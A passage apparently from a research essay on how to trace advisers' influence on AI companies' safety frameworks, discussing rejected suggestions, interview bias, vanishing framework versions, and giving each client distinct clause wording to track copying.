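Some of these findings could occur together. If an adviser pasted in a rival's public text, for example, the drafts would show both the adviser's role and the copied source. A researcher would then need to ask what the company would have done without the adviser. Rejected suggestions would help answer this. If advisers proposed many things and companies accepted only what their rivals had already published, the advisers had less influence than one would infer from their client lists.

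Interviews could fill gaps, but advisers may exaggerate their influence, and companies may prefer to present a policy as their own work. A researcher should ask drafters where a clause came from before showing them the matching text, and should question the adviser separately. Interviewing people at companies whose frameworks turned out differently would also help, because a study of G42 alone would make it look as if companies always follow their advisers' advice.

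The documents are already becoming harder to find. Zhu could not retrieve three known framework versions, and Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier texts of its compliance framework from the site that hosts it. Private drafts are unlikely to survive any better unless someone decides to keep them.

A company that uses the standard wording of METR's example framework reveals almost nothing about whom it consulted. An adviser could make future advice easier to trace by giving each client slightly different but equally strong wording for the same clause, and keeping a dated record of who received which version. If one client's wording later appeared in the framework of a company the adviser had never met, the adviser could use the record to trace it to that client, though the company might have copied it from the client's published framework.
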